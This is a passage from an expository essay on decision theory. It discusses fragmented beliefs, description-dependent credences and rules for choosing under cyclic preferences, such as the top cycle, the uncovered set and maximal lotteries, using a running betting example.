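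| Condition | Credence that "dreamt" is an English word ending in MT |
|---|---|
| Working on the puzzle, with "dreamt" in mind | 0.99 |
| Working on the puzzle, without "dreamt" in mind | 0.01 |

The decision rule is to maximise expected utility using the credences in the row for the present condition. If the agent's table has only one row, this is ordinary expected utility maximisation.

Elga and Rayo hold that a belief belongs to the whole table, so the low figure in the second row does not mean that the solver doubts how to spell "dreamt". If confidence in one row were enough for belief, the solver would believe both that "dreamt" ends in MT and that it doesn't. If belief required confidence in every row, she would not believe that it ends in MT. They propose instead crediting an agent with whatever beliefs would predict roughly the same behaviour as its table.

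The table also gets round the argument about long proofs. In each row, the agent must respect the obvious entailments among the sentences it is attending to, and those built directly from them. It can respect every step of a proof in some row or other without having any row that covers the whole proof. (A row can be coherent and still miss an entailment because Elga and Rayo treat logical ignorance as uncertainty about what sentences mean. Watson's credences are spread over possibilities in some of which a complicated sentence doesn't mean what it actually means.)

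Thinking then consists of moving attention from one sentence to another. Suppose Watson can pay £5 for a bet that pays £100 if a certain complicated sentence about the weather is true. At first he thinks it might be true. He then attends to one piece at a time and finds that the first amounts to "it is sunny", the second to "it is not both sunny and windy", and the third to "it is windy". The three cannot all be true, so he declines the bet. At each step, he adds what he has noticed to every row of his table. He can also use the expected utility rule to choose what to think about next, by asking whether he is likely to learn more from a new piece of the sentence than from an old one.

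### Two rows for the bettor

The bettor needs two rows because she gives rain a credence of 0.6 when she considers it alone and 0.4 when she adds up the windy and still cases. Bet 1 is on rain, Bet 2 is on no rain, and Bet 3 is the free ticket on wind. The first row below is one coherent way to assign credences to the four kinds of weather so that rain totals 0.6.

| What she has in mind | Rain, windy | Rain, still | Dry, windy | Dry, still | Scores of Bets 1, 2, 3 |
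|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2, 0, 1 |
| Rain and wind | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0, 2, 1 |

If the menu contains only Bets 1 and 2, she uses the first row and takes Bet 1. If it includes Bet 3, she thinks of the wind, uses the second row, and takes Bet 2 over Bet 3, Bet 3 over Bet 1, and Bet 2 when all three are available. These are the same cyclic choices as before, but each is now best by the credences she uses, and her preferences within each row are complete and transitive.

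More thinking of Watson's kind would not help her. Both rows are already consistent with the logic of "rain", "wind" and "and", so adding logical information would not change them. The rows give different probabilities for rain, and Elga and Rayo's account of thinking gives her no way to resolve the difference.

### Preferences that depend on the description

Economists can give a similar account without mentioning parts of a mind. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, describes someone who thinks a war between two countries is likely. When asked about an attack by the first country and an attack by the second, this person thinks each is very unlikely, having failed to notice that a war requires one of them.

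Ahn and Ergin, whose agent divides the weight of each event by the total weight of the events listed, show exactly which preferences fit this model. Within any one description, the agent's preferences must satisfy the usual conditions for expected utility. If the agent's preference between two bets also had to be the same under every description, the result would be ordinary expected utility with one set of probabilities. Ahn and Ergin drop that condition and put two weaker ones in its place, which apply when the agent compares bets using the coarsest description that covers both:

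- If two bets differ only when some event happens, the agent's preference between them must not depend on what they pay otherwise, and so must not depend on how anyone describes the other cases.
- There must be no cycles among simple tickets in which neighbouring tickets cannot both win.

They prove that preferences satisfy all these conditions exactly when some set of weights and some utility function produce them. The second condition is unnecessary if descriptions only become more detailed, as they do when nobody can forget a possibility once someone has mentioned it.

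The weights can be as crude as 1 for every event. The eighteenth-century mathematician Jean d'Alembert put the probability of at least one head in two tosses of a fair coin at 2/3. He listed three cases (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second, and no heads) and treated them as equally likely. If he had given the same weights to all four possible sequences, he would have reached the correct answer, 3/4.

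Weights like these allow predictions. If we use the bettor's own credences as weights, her credence in rain should vary as follows.

| How someone describes the weather | Weights | Credence in rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain; dry | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Rain; dry and windy; dry and still | 0.6, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rain and windy; rain and still; dry | 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5 |
| All four kinds | 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 |

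An observer who had seen her bet only under the first and last descriptions could not fill in the two middle rows. Those two descriptions have no event in common, so her bets under them don't fix the size of the first two weights relative to the other four. But the theory still requires her odds on rain under the two middle descriptions to have the same product as her odds under the other two, which is 3/2 × 2/3 = 1. If her credence in rain were 0.6 under the second description, it would have to be 0.4 under the third. An access table alone imposes no such restriction, because the credences in one row do not limit those in another.

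Dietrich uses different axioms, closer to Savage's, and also finds that the relative probabilities of two events stay the same when only the description of other events changes. In his model, an agent can also describe outcomes more or less finely, so its utilities may change along with its probabilities.

### Beliefs as answers to questions

Seth Yalcin and other philosophers have proposed that a belief is an answer to a particular question, where a question is a partition of the possibilities. *Questions in Action* (Hoek 2022) explains how such beliefs guide choices. A choice raises a question if any complete answer to it would determine the value of every option, and the agent then acts on its answer to that question. For example, someone writing "dreamt" in a letter faces the question of how to spell the word, which she can answer. When she has to fill in a crossword blank that ends in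 MT, she faces the question of which English words end in MT, and she has no answer to that.

Beliefs about separate questions can contradict one another. Hoek imagines Mandy, a criminology student who knows that Detroit had over 200 murders last year. Someone tells her that the whole state of Michigan had 120, and she accepts it without thinking of Detroit. She will now rely on 120 in any choice that depends on the state's number, and on "over 200" in any choice that depends on Detroit's. A bookmaker could exploit her by combining a bet on each. Once she considers the two numbers together, she forms a view about the pair, which protects her from Dutch books on the pair.

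Some questions are not separate, however. "What month is it?" is part of "What is the date?", because anyone who gives the date has also given the month. Hoek argues that an agent's views on a question and on its parts must agree. Any choice that raises the smaller question also raises the larger one, so the agent would have to act on both views at once, which it can't do if they conflict.

Hoek's theory is about outright beliefs, but if we extend his requirement to credences, it rules out the bettor's answers. "Will it rain?" is part of "Which of the four kinds of weather will it be?", so nobody could give rain 0.6 on the first question and 0.4 on the second, as she does. The theory could describe her only as someone who has no view about the four kinds of weather until Bet 3 comes up, and who then changes her mind about rain. Yalcin's version can accommodate her more easily, since it keeps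 answers to different questions separate. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal (2024), in *Idle Questions*, object that Hoek ties belief to action too rigidly, and that his account still attributes too much logical insight to agents.

### How many parts are too many?

A theory that can add a new set of beliefs for every choice it fails to explain will fit any behaviour, so it predicts nothing. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, "Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience"*, points out that there is always some way to pair sets of beliefs with situations that matches what a person does. Hoek has a similar worry. When we see someone calmly drinking tea, we infer that they don't think it is poisoned, but we couldn't infer this if people often failed to act on such beliefs.

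Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, measure how serious this problem is. They consider agents that choose exactly one option from every menu, and allow an explanation to use several rankings of the options. The explanation succeeds if the choice from each menu is the top available option in at least one ranking. They prove that for *N* options, *N* − 1 rankings are always enough:

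1. Pick any option *b* that the agent does not choose from the full menu.
2. For every other option, write a ranking that puts that option first and *b* second.
3. If the agent chooses something other than *b* from a menu, the ranking headed by that choice explains it.
4. If the agent chooses *b*, the menu must lack some option, because *b* is not the choice from the full menu. The ranking headed by a missing option explains the choice, since *b* comes next.

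With three bets, therefore, two rankings can explain any pattern of choices. There are 24 ways to choose one bet from each of the four menus that offer at least two, and only 6 of these fit a single ranking. The bettor's choices fit the rankings from her two rows, 1-3-2 and 2-3-1, but they fit 2-1-3 and 3-1-2 equally well, and she doesn't rank the bets in either of those orders in any row. Her choices among the three bets therefore provide no evidence that her mind has two parts, or of what those parts would be.

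Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, *N*, grows, the share of choice functions that need fewer than *N* − 1 rankings shrinks to zero. With 100 options, almost every choice function needs 99 rankings. So if two rankings explain an agent's choices among 100 options, the observer has found a real pattern. For example, the diner who trusted the kitchen only when it served frog legs needs two rankings however long the menu is.

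The number of rankings is only a rough guide to how good an explanation is. Someone who always orders the second-cheapest wine follows a very simple rule, but explaining their choices from a list of 16 wines takes four rankings. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the two rankings for the diner are convincing partly because it is easy to say when each applies.

A theory of divided minds needs a rule of that kind, and the rule must not depend on the choices it is supposed to explain. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask for conditions narrow enough to capture most of what the agent does and broad enough to keep the description systematic. This is sensible but leaves a lot to the observer's judgement. Ahn and Ergin make the agent's credences depend on the description it is given, and Hoek makes the relevant belief depend on the payoffs. Both of these proposals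 can be wrong about a new case, so they are easier to test than Elga and Rayo's.

An experimenter could run such a test by offering the bettor Bets 1 and 2 again with the same payoffs, but listing all four kinds of weather. Ahn and Ergin's model predicts that she will switch from Bet 1 to Bet 2, and so does her access table if the list makes her think of the wind. On Hoek's theory, the new list does not change which questions the choice raises, so she should switch only if reading the list changes her mind about rain.

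### Are the parts themselves realistic?

Dividing a mind into consistent parts may leave the original problem within each part. Bjerring and Tang argue that each part is still far too good at logic. On Stalnaker's model, a part is a set of possible worlds, and it contains whatever is true in all of them. If a part contains a few premises and some basic rules of inference, these are true in every one of its worlds, and so is anything that follows from them, however long the proof. Someone who learned two premises and a couple of rules in a first logic class would immediately know extremely complicated theorems.

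Bjerring and Tang consider two replies a defender could give. The first is to divide the mind so finely that no part ever holds both the premises and the rules. But then the agent might miss even the simplest inferences, which Elga and Rayo want their agents to be able to make. The second is to say that people know a rule only in particular cases and never in general. Bjerring and Tang think this is arbitrary, since logic students plainly learn general rules.

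Elga and Rayo's model limits each row to the sentences the agent is attending to, but Bjerring and Tang doubt that this limit is enough. If Watson is attending to "it is sunny", "it is windy" and the rule for "and", they see no reason why he should miss a slightly longer combination of the same two sentences. Elga and Rayo could answer that a general rule, like other beliefs, belongs to the whole table, so Watson can know it without any row containing it in full. That would block the argument, but they would then have to explain why he can apply the rule to some sentences he is attending to and not to others.

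Elga and Rayo admit that their requirement is already demanding. In an example they credit to Sinan Dogramaci, a poker player is waiting for a card from a shuffled deck. Her credence is 4/52 that it will be an ace, 13/52 that it will be a heart, and 1/52 that it will be the ace of hearts. If she has aces and hearts in mind, they require her credence that it will be an ace or a heart to be 16/52. Many people would need a moment to work that out, and few would call them irrational for it.

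These objections are about logical ability, so they have little effect on the two-row description of the bettor, in which the rows differ over the chance of rain. They do affect the broader claim that an inconsistent person is a collection of consistent ones.

In *Logical omniscience* (2026), Wolfgang Schwarz proposes a different approach. He describes making a chess move that let his opponent checkmate him in two moves. He knew how every piece could move and could easily have combined two or three of the relevant facts, but he failed to combine seven or eight. Dividing his knowledge into parts doesn't explain this, because the difficulty grew with the number of facts. Schwarz thinks a better theory would describe how an agent stores information and converts it into the form a decision requires. An example from Elga and Rayo illustrates this. A phone book sorted by number contains the same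 entries as one sorted by name, but only the first lets you quickly find out who has a given number.

On this view, the bettor might have a single store of information about the weather and two ways of getting an estimate from it. She can estimate the chance of rain directly, or she can estimate the chances of rain with wind and rain without wind and add them. The two methods give different answers. This seems closer to how people think, but it does not yet predict anything about her bets. Schwarz is unsure whether any simple theory of storage and retrieval exists, since how they work may depend on the details of each agent's mind.

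### Whose preference does a choice reveal?

When the bettor takes Bet 1 over Bet 2, her choice reveals how she ranks them when she is thinking only about rain. Daniel Hausman defined a preference as a ranking in light of everything the agent considers relevant. By that standard her choice may not reveal a preference, because she considers the wind relevant whenever she thinks of it, and she hasn't thought of it here.

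We could still give her a single ranking by choosing the one that best predicts her behaviour, which is how Elga and Rayo attribute beliefs. The ranking 2-3-1 correctly predicts her choice from three of the four menus, and 1-3-2 from only one. But if every bookmaker she meets offers only bets on rain, 1-3-2 will predict her choices better. The preference we attribute to her would then depend on the bookmakers she meets as well as on her own mind.

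An agent's utilities may also vary from one condition to another. Elga and Rayo mention this possibility, and Egan gives the example of someone who decides to eat a cake while thinking about how delicious it is and not about health. If both utilities and credences can change between choices, an observer has even less chance of telling them apart. Egan adds that an agent can make the best choice by the beliefs it has in mind and still be at fault for not having others in mind. For example, someone who works late because they have forgotten a promise to collect the children from school has maximised expected utility by the beliefs they were using, but is still at fault for forgetting the promise.

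The preferences we can most safely attribute to the whole agent are those that hold in every row. The bettor ranks the three bets in opposite orders in her two rows, so she has no such preference between any two of them. But in both rows she would rather hold Bet 1 than hold it and be £1.50 poorer. The bookmaker's three swaps frustrate that preference, and the last one tempts her only if she has stopped thinking about the wind.

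## What should be chosen when no option is best?

Dividing the bettor's mind into parts helps explain her choices, but it does not determine which bet she should take. When she compares the bets in pairs, she still prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2, Bet 2 to Bet 3, and Bet 3 to Bet 1. She could change her beliefs or her preferences, but if she keeps them, she needs a choice rule that works without a maximal option. Mongin distinguishes an agent's use of a choice rule as advice from a theorist's use of it to model what the agent does. A rule can be good for one purpose and bad for the other.

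### When a maximal option must exist

An agent without a preference cycle always has a maximal option on a finite menu, but may have none on an infinite one. Suppose someone offers a customer any sum she names below £10, including fractions of a penny. She prefers more money to less, so her preferences contain no cycle, but whatever sum she names, she could have named a larger one.

In *Maximal Elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets* (1975), Theodore Bergstrom proved that two further conditions guarantee a maximal option. First, the menu must be compact. For sums of money, this means that the sums lie within a fixed range and that the menu includes any sum its other sums approach, as it would if the customer could also name £10. Second, the preferences must be continuous, so that an agent who prefers A to B also prefers A to everything close enough to B.

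If no option on a compact menu is maximal, every option has a better one, which by continuity also beats everything in a small region around the worse one. Because the menu is compact, finitely many of these regions cover it. There is therefore a finite list of options such that everything on the menu, including each member of the list, is worse than something on the list. This list is a finite menu with no maximal option, so the agent's preferences must contain a cycle.

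Even an agent with cyclic preferences has a maximal option if it can mix its options freely. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) starts from a 1971 theorem by Hugo Sonnenschein. The theorem requires the menu to be compact, and also convex, meaning that it includes every mixture of its options. The preferences must be continuous and convex, so an agent who prefers both A and B to C also prefers any mixture of A and B to C.

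The proof can use the same finite list. For each option on the menu, we blend the members of the list that beat it, in proportions that vary continuously with the option. By convexity, the agent prefers the blend to the option. But Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that at least one option equals its own blend. The agent would then prefer that option to itself, which is impossible. This is why Shafer's consumer, whose preferences over rice, beans and lentils were cyclic but convex, could always find a best purchase.

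Theorems of this kind apply to markets as well as shoppers. *When Non-transitive Relations Take Maxima and Competitive Equilibria Can't Be Beat* constructs a relation whose maximal element must be a competitive equilibrium, a set of prices and purchases at which supply matches demand.

The bettor has a cycle and only three separate bets, so neither theorem helps her. She could settle for an option that is not maximal. Bossert and Suzumura study a standard under which a choice need only be at least as good as some reference option, such as the one the agent already has. If the bettor holds Bet 1, she may keep it or swap it for Bet 3, but not for Bet 2. She can always meet this standard by keeping what she has. However, every swap in the bookmaker's money pump also meets it, since she preferred each new bet to the old one even after paying the fee.

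### The top cycle

The top cycle is the smallest group of options such that the agent strictly prefers every option in the group to every option outside it. *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* (2008) traces the idea to work by Good in 1971 and Smith in 1973. The political scientist Thomas Schwartz developed it into a general account of rational choice, though his version can be narrower when the agent is indifferent between some options. A finite menu always has a top cycle, because the whole menu counts as such a group if no smaller one does.

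For the bettor, the top cycle contains all three bets. It cannot contain only one or two, because she would then prefer a bet outside it to a bet inside it.

Now suppose the bookmaker adds Bet 4, which pays £5.90 if it rains and loses £4.10 if it doesn't. That is 10p worse than Bet 1 in every kind of weather, so nobody who can have Bet 1 should take Bet 4. The table shows by how many pounds the bettor prefers the bet in each row to the bet in each column. She compares each pair using the coarsest partition that determines what both bets pay.

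| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | 0 | 2 | −1 | 0.10 |
| Bet 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 | −1.90 |
| Bet 3 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Bet 4 | −0.10 | 1.90 | −1.10 | 0 |

Bet 4 loses to Bets 1 and 3 but beats Bet 2. The three original bets therefore no longer all beat every bet outside their group, so the top cycle grows to include Bet 4.

*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) proves that an option belongs to the top cycle exactly when a chain of weak preferences leads from it to every other option on the menu. Bet 4 qualifies because it beats Bet 2, which beats Bet 3, which beats Bet 1. An agent that considers its options one at a time can follow such a chain backwards. If the bettor starts with Bet 1, then considers Bets 3, 2 and 4 in that order and always keeps the one she prefers, she ends up with Bet 4. The top cycle therefore describes well where this kind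 of search can end, but it is poor advice because it lets her take a bet that is certain to pay less than another on the menu.

Like any rule that follows the bettor's cyclic preferences when choosing between two options, the top cycle violates contraction consistency. But it satisfies expansion consistency, because an option with chains to everything on two menus also has chains to everything on the combined menu. It is also stable, which means removing options the rule rejects does not change which options it allows. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) studies stability in detail.

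### The uncovered set

A narrower rule can exclude Bet 4. Option A covers option B if the agent strictly prefers A to B and everything that beats A also beats B. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers. Bet 1 covers Bet 4 because it beats Bet 4, and Bet 3, the only bet that beats Bet 1, also beats Bet 4. No bet covers Bet 1, 2 or 3, so these three form the uncovered set. For example, Bet 3 beats Bet 1 but does not cover it, because Bet 2 beats Bet 3 but not Bet 1.

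Covering cannot form a cycle, even when the agent's preferences do. If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. A finite menu therefore has at least one uncovered option. If one option beats all the others, the uncovered set and the top cycle each contain only that option, as *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) notes.

When the agent is indifferent between some options, "everything that beats A also beats B" can have several meanings, which *Uncovered Sets* (Duggan, 2011) compares. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. Under a definition that Gillies introduced in 1959, A covers B because nothing is strictly better than A, so the allowed choices are A and C. Under Bordes's 1983 definition, A covers B only if everything at least as good as A is also at least as good as B. C is as good as A but worse than B, so A does not cover B. B does cover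 C, so the allowed choices are A and B. McKelvey's definition requires both conditions, so no option covers any other and all three are allowed. The three definitions always agree when there are no ties, as with the bettor's four bets.

Without ties, an option is uncovered exactly when it beats every other option either directly or in two steps, by beating something that beats the other option. Bet 4 needs three steps to reach Bet 1, so it is covered. The uncovered set satisfies expansion consistency, because an option that can reach everything on each of two menus in at most two steps can do the same on the combined menu. Like the top cycle, the uncovered set violates contraction consistency.

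The uncovered set also handles near-copies better than the top cycle does. Bet 3 beats both Bet 1 and Bet 4, and both of them beat Bet 2, so Bets 1 and 4 are near-copies. A composition-consistent rule first treats such a group as a single option. If it allows the group, it then chooses within it as if the group were a separate menu. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) reports that the uncovered set meets this condition when there are no ties, while the top cycle does not. Given only Bets 1 and 4, the bettor would take Bet 1, so a composition-consistent rule cannot allow Bet 4.

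Even so, the uncovered set does not always exclude an option that pays less in every case. Recall the sweetened version of Bet 1, which pays a penny more in still weather and 2p more in windy weather. On a menu with Bet 1 and Bet 2, the bettor's preferences are as follows:

- She prefers the sweetened bet to Bet 1 by 1.5p, using the four-way partition.
- She prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2 by £2, using the partition into rain and no rain.
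- She prefers Bet 2 to the sweetened bet by just under £2, using the four-way partition again.

These three bets also form a cycle, so none covers another. The uncovered set therefore includes Bet 1, even though the sweetened bet always pays more. The uncovered set is sure to exclude an option that always pays less than another only if everything that beats the better-paying option also beats the worse one. The bettor violates this condition because adding a few pennies to Bet 1 changes the partition she uses.

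### How an agent could settle on one bet

The uncovered set still leaves the bettor with three bets, and whichever she is about to take, she can think of one she likes better. Vartiainen (2006), in *Cognitive Equilibrium*, shows how an agent like this can stop deliberating. The agent considers one option at a time and can take it or think of another. It remembers what it has considered and can foresee how its deliberation would continue.

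Suppose the bettor is considering Bet 1 and plans that, if she ever switches to a bet she likes better, she will make one more such switch and then stop. Switching from Bet 1 to Bet 3 would lead her on to Bet 2, which she likes less than Bet 1, so she takes Bet 1. She also has no reason to abandon the plan halfway. If she had switched to Bet 3, she would gladly switch again to Bet 2. At Bet 2, she would not switch to Bet 1, because the plan would then take her to Bet 3, which she likes less than Bet 2.

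Vartiainen proves that an agent with cyclic preferences needs memory to settle on an option when none is best. If it decides what to do based only on the option it has in mind, it can settle only on an option that beats every other. With memory, it can settle only on options in the "ultimate uncovered set". To find this set, we find the uncovered set, discard all other options, and repeat the process on those that remain until no more drop out. We have to repeat it because discarding a covered option can cause another to become covered. The bettor could therefore settle on Bet 1, 2 or 3, but never on Bet 4.

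The bet she takes depends on which one she thinks of first. Vartiainen's account gives her a reason to stop deliberating but no reason to consider one bet before another, so it is more useful for explaining how people make up their minds than for advising them.

### Maximal lotteries

The agent could also choose at random, using a maximal lottery. A lottery gives each option a probability of being chosen, and it is maximal if the agent prefers no other lottery to it, including one that is certain to pick a particular option. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) credits the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984.

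To find such a lottery, we need to know the agent's preferences between lotteries. In a theory that Fishburn introduced in 1982, a function φ gives a number to each pair of lotteries, and the agent prefers *p* to *q* exactly when φ(*p*, *q*) is positive. Fishburn called φ a skew-symmetric bilinear utility function. Skew-symmetric means that φ(*q*, *p*) = −φ(*p*, *q*), so the agent prefers *p* to *q* exactly as strongly as it disprefers *q* to *p*. Bilinear means that the number for two lotteries is an average over the pairs of options they might produce:

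φ(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*a*) *q*(*b*) φ(*a*, *b*),

where the sum covers every option *a* that *p* might produce and every option *b* that *q* might produce. If φ(*p*, *q*) is simply the utility of *p* minus the utility of *q*, this is ordinary expected utility. Brandl and Brandt show that an agent's preferences fit some function of this kind exactly when they are continuous, convex and symmetric. The symmetry condition concerns how the agent's indifferences among mixtures of three lotteries fit together.

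For the three bets, we can use the margins in the table: 2 for Bet 1 over Bet 2, 1 for Bet 2 over Bet 3, and 1 for Bet 3 over Bet 1. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ be the probabilities that a lottery gives to the bets. The bettor prefers no single bet to the lottery if

- against Bet 1, *p*₃ − 2*p*₂ ≥ 0
- against Bet 2, 2*p*₁ − *p*₃ ≥ 0
- against Bet 3, *p*₂ − *p*₁ ≥ 0.

Together these require *p*₃ ≥ 2*p*₂ ≥ 2*p*₁ ≥ *p*₃, so all the terms are equal. The probabilities are therefore 1/4 for Bet 1, 1/4 for Bet 2 and 1/2 for Bet 3. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Bet 3 is the most likely to be chosen because the largest margin is between Bets 1 and 2.

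If no single bet beats the lottery, no other lottery does either, because φ for a lottery is an average of φ's values for single bets. Adding Bet 4 doesn't change the lottery. The lottery beats Bet 4 by 10p, so Bet 4 gets a probability of zero.

We can also think of this as a game like rock, paper, scissors. Two players each secretly choose a bet, and the player whose bet loses the comparison pays the other the margin. A maximal lottery is a strategy that never loses on average, and the minimax theorem of game theory guarantees that one exists. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) explains that the lottery can give a single option a probability of 1 only if nothing beats that option. The rule therefore agrees with the usual theory whenever there is a maximal option.

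Brandl and Brandt also consider agents whose preferences specify which of two options is better but not by how much. Every margin is then the same size, so each of the three bets would get a probability of 1/3.

The rule satisfies both contraction and expansion consistency if every menu includes all mixtures of its options. This holds even for an agent whose preferences between bets form a cycle. Contraction consistency applies only when the chosen option is still on the shorter menu, and removing Bet 3 also removes the lottery that the bettor chose, since half its probability was on Bet 3. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that, among voting rules that choose by lottery, maximal lotteries are also the only ones that satisfy both composition consistency and the requirement that if two groups of voters would separately choose the same lottery, they must also choose it together.

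The lottery also answers the money pump, but only until the draw. Before then, as Brandl and Brandt suggest, an agent that could choose any mixture would pick its favourite and refuse every later offer. But if the lottery gives the bettor Bet 1, she will again prefer Bet 3 and will pay to swap.

This problem does not arise if the agent can divide something among the options instead of choosing one at random. In Brandl and Brandt's main example, 100 delegates have to choose between four ways of dividing a national budget. Majorities prefer proposal A to B by 40 votes, B to C by 10, and C to A by 10. The resulting mixture is 1/6 of A, 1/6 of B and 2/3 of C, with no weight on the fourth proposal. This mixture is itself a budget, which gives, for example, 30% to health and 25% to education. The bettor could likewise hold a quarter of Bet 1, a quarter of Bet 2 and half of Bet 3. She would then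 receive £1.50 if it is windy and 50p if it isn't, and her payout would not depend on rain, the subject on which her credences conflict.

### Would the bettor accept the lottery?

The calculation assumes that the bettor's preferences between lotteries are averages of her preferences between bets. This is true if she compares every pair of bets that two lotteries might produce, each pair on its own partition, and averages the margins, but not if she treats a lottery as one more bet and looks for a partition that determines what it pays.

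The lottery's payoff depends on the wind as well as the rain, so she would have to compare it with Bet 2 on the four-way partition. On that partition, Bet 2 scores 2 and the lottery scores 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × 1 = 1. She therefore prefers Bet 2, although by the bilinear formula she should be indifferent.

No other lottery does better:

1. If a lottery gives Bet 3 any chance at all, she compares it with Bet 2 on the four-way partition. Bet 2 has the highest score there, so she prefers Bet 2.
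2. If a lottery gives chances only to Bets 1 and 2, its payoff doesn't depend on the wind. She compares it with Bet 1 on the rain partition and prefers Bet 1, unless the lottery is certain to produce Bet 1.
3. If it is certain to produce Bet 1, she prefers Bet 3.

The bettor's preferences are not continuous. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) defines continuity to mean that small changes in two lotteries will not reverse a strict preference between them. She prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2 by £2. If we give her a one-in-a-million chance of receiving Bet 3 instead of Bet 1, she has to think about the wind, and she prefers Bet 2 by almost £2.

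Maximal lotteries are therefore good advice only for an agent that averages its comparisons. Even then, the advice can be bad if the agent's preferences between bets are strange enough. When the options are the sweetened bet, Bet 1 and Bet 2, the maximal lottery gives Bet 1 a probability of about 0.496, although the sweetened bet pays more than Bet 1 in any weather. As a description of behaviour, the rule has the advantage of being precise. It predicts that an agent offered the original three bets would take Bet 3 about half the time.

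### Eliminating options in stages

Many people choose from a long menu by narrowing it down. Mongin describes an employer, based on an example by Tversky, who cares more about intelligence than experience but measures intelligence with a test that may be wrong by up to 3 points. Three people apply:

| Applicant | Test score | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 115 | 7 |
| Ben | 117 | 3 |
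| Cal | 120 | 0 |

The employer ignores test-score differences of 3 points or less and looks at experience instead. Comparing two applicants at a time, the employer prefers Ann to Ben and Ben to Cal on experience, but Cal to Ann on the test, so the preferences form a cycle. With all three applicants, the employer can apply the test first. This eliminates Ann, who scored more than 3 points below Cal, and leaves Ben and Cal. The employer then chooses Ben over Cal on experience.

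Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, study agents that apply the same two criteria, in the same order, to every menu. The agents eliminate every option that is worse than another by the first criterion, then use the second to pick a single option from those that remain.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that an agent's choices fit this procedure exactly when they satisfy expansion consistency and a weaker form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose someone chooses steak when the only alternative is fish, and still chooses steak when many pizzas are added to the menu. Under the second condition, they cannot choose fish from a menu of steak, fish and just a few of those pizzas. If no pizza on the long menu gave them a reason to switch from steak to fish, a shorter selection should not either.

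The bettor passes this test with the three original bets if she chooses Bet 2 from the full menu and follows her cycle when offered two bets at a time. We can describe her as first comparing the pairs in which the wind matters. She eliminates Bet 1 in favour of Bet 3, and Bet 3 in favour of Bet 2, which leaves Bet 2. If the wind doesn't matter in any pair on the menu, she uses her second criterion, rain alone, and prefers Bet 1 to Bet 2.

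The procedure cannot explain her switch from Bet 1 to Bet 2 when the menu included an overpriced ticket on wind. This violated expansion consistency, and Manzini and Mariotti show that no sequence of criteria, however long, can explain this kind of switch, because an option that wins every pairwise comparison cannot be eliminated at any stage.

Restrictions like these make the theory easier to test than one that lets an agent use a different ranking on each menu. Kalai and colleagues could use two rankings to explain all 24 patterns of choice among three bets, since they placed no limits on when each ranking applies. Two criteria in a fixed order can explain only 12 patterns, of which 6 fit a single ranking and 6 are cycles.

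Manzini and Mariotti offer their conditions as a test of how people choose, and set aside whether the conditions are reasonable. That is sensible, because the order of elimination can decide the result. Suppose the bettor's first criterion contains only one of her three preferences, and her second contains the other two. If the first contains her preference for Bet 2 over Bet 3, she will take Bet 1. If it contains Bet 1 over Bet 2, she will take Bet 3, and if it contains Bet 3 over Bet 1, she will take Bet 2. The procedure is therefore useful advice only to someone with a reason to put one criterion first, as the employer has.

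### Firm and tentative preferences

Some of the bettor's preferences deserve more trust than others. Her preference for Bet 1 over Bet 4 is obvious, since Bet 1 always pays more, but her preference for Bet 1 over Bet 2 depends on whether she is thinking about the wind. Nishimura and Ok represent an agent by two relations. The core preference contains the comparisons the agent finds obvious, and it is transitive but may leave some options unranked. The revealed preference records which option the agent would choose from each pair, so it is complete, though it may have cycles.

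The two relations must satisfy two conditions together. If the agent firmly prefers A to B, it must choose A over B. If it would also choose B over C, it must be willing to choose A over C, and the same applies if it would choose A over B and firmly prefers B to C. Nishimura and Ok call such a pair of relations a preference structure. They prove that we can interpret any preference structure as a collection of partial rankings, like the views of several selves. The core preference contains the comparisons that all the selves agree on, and the revealed preference contains every comparison that at least one self supports.

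The proposed rule for choosing has two steps. The agent first discards every option to which it firmly prefers another, then finds the top cycle of the revealed preference among the options that remain. With the four bets, the bettor discards Bet 4 because they firmly prefer Bet 1, and the rule allows Bets 1, 2 and 3. Discarding options first corrects the main fault of the top cycle, which was that it could include an option that pays less than another in every case.

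The combined rule keeps the top cycle's stability, so removing options that the agent would not choose never changes its choices. It also always allows an option that the agent would be willing to choose over each other option in a pairwise choice. But it can violate both contraction and expansion consistency. For example, an option may belong to the top cycle on each of two menus but not be chosen from the combined menu, because the first step removes the options that linked it to the rest.

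The rule can serve as advice to act on firm preferences before doubtful ones, but it often leaves several options. Nishimura and Ok prove that if the rule picks exactly one option from every finite menu, the agent's revealed preference must be transitive. An agent with cyclic preferences therefore needs another way to make the final choice.

As a description, it lets an observer work out which preferences are firm. If an agent never chooses Bet 4 when Bet 1 is available, the observer can count the preference for Bet 1 over Bet 4 as firm. Nishimura and Ok show that, for a wide range of menus, if any preference structure explains an agent's choices, the structure found this way also explains them and attributes as many firm preferences to the agent as the choices allow.

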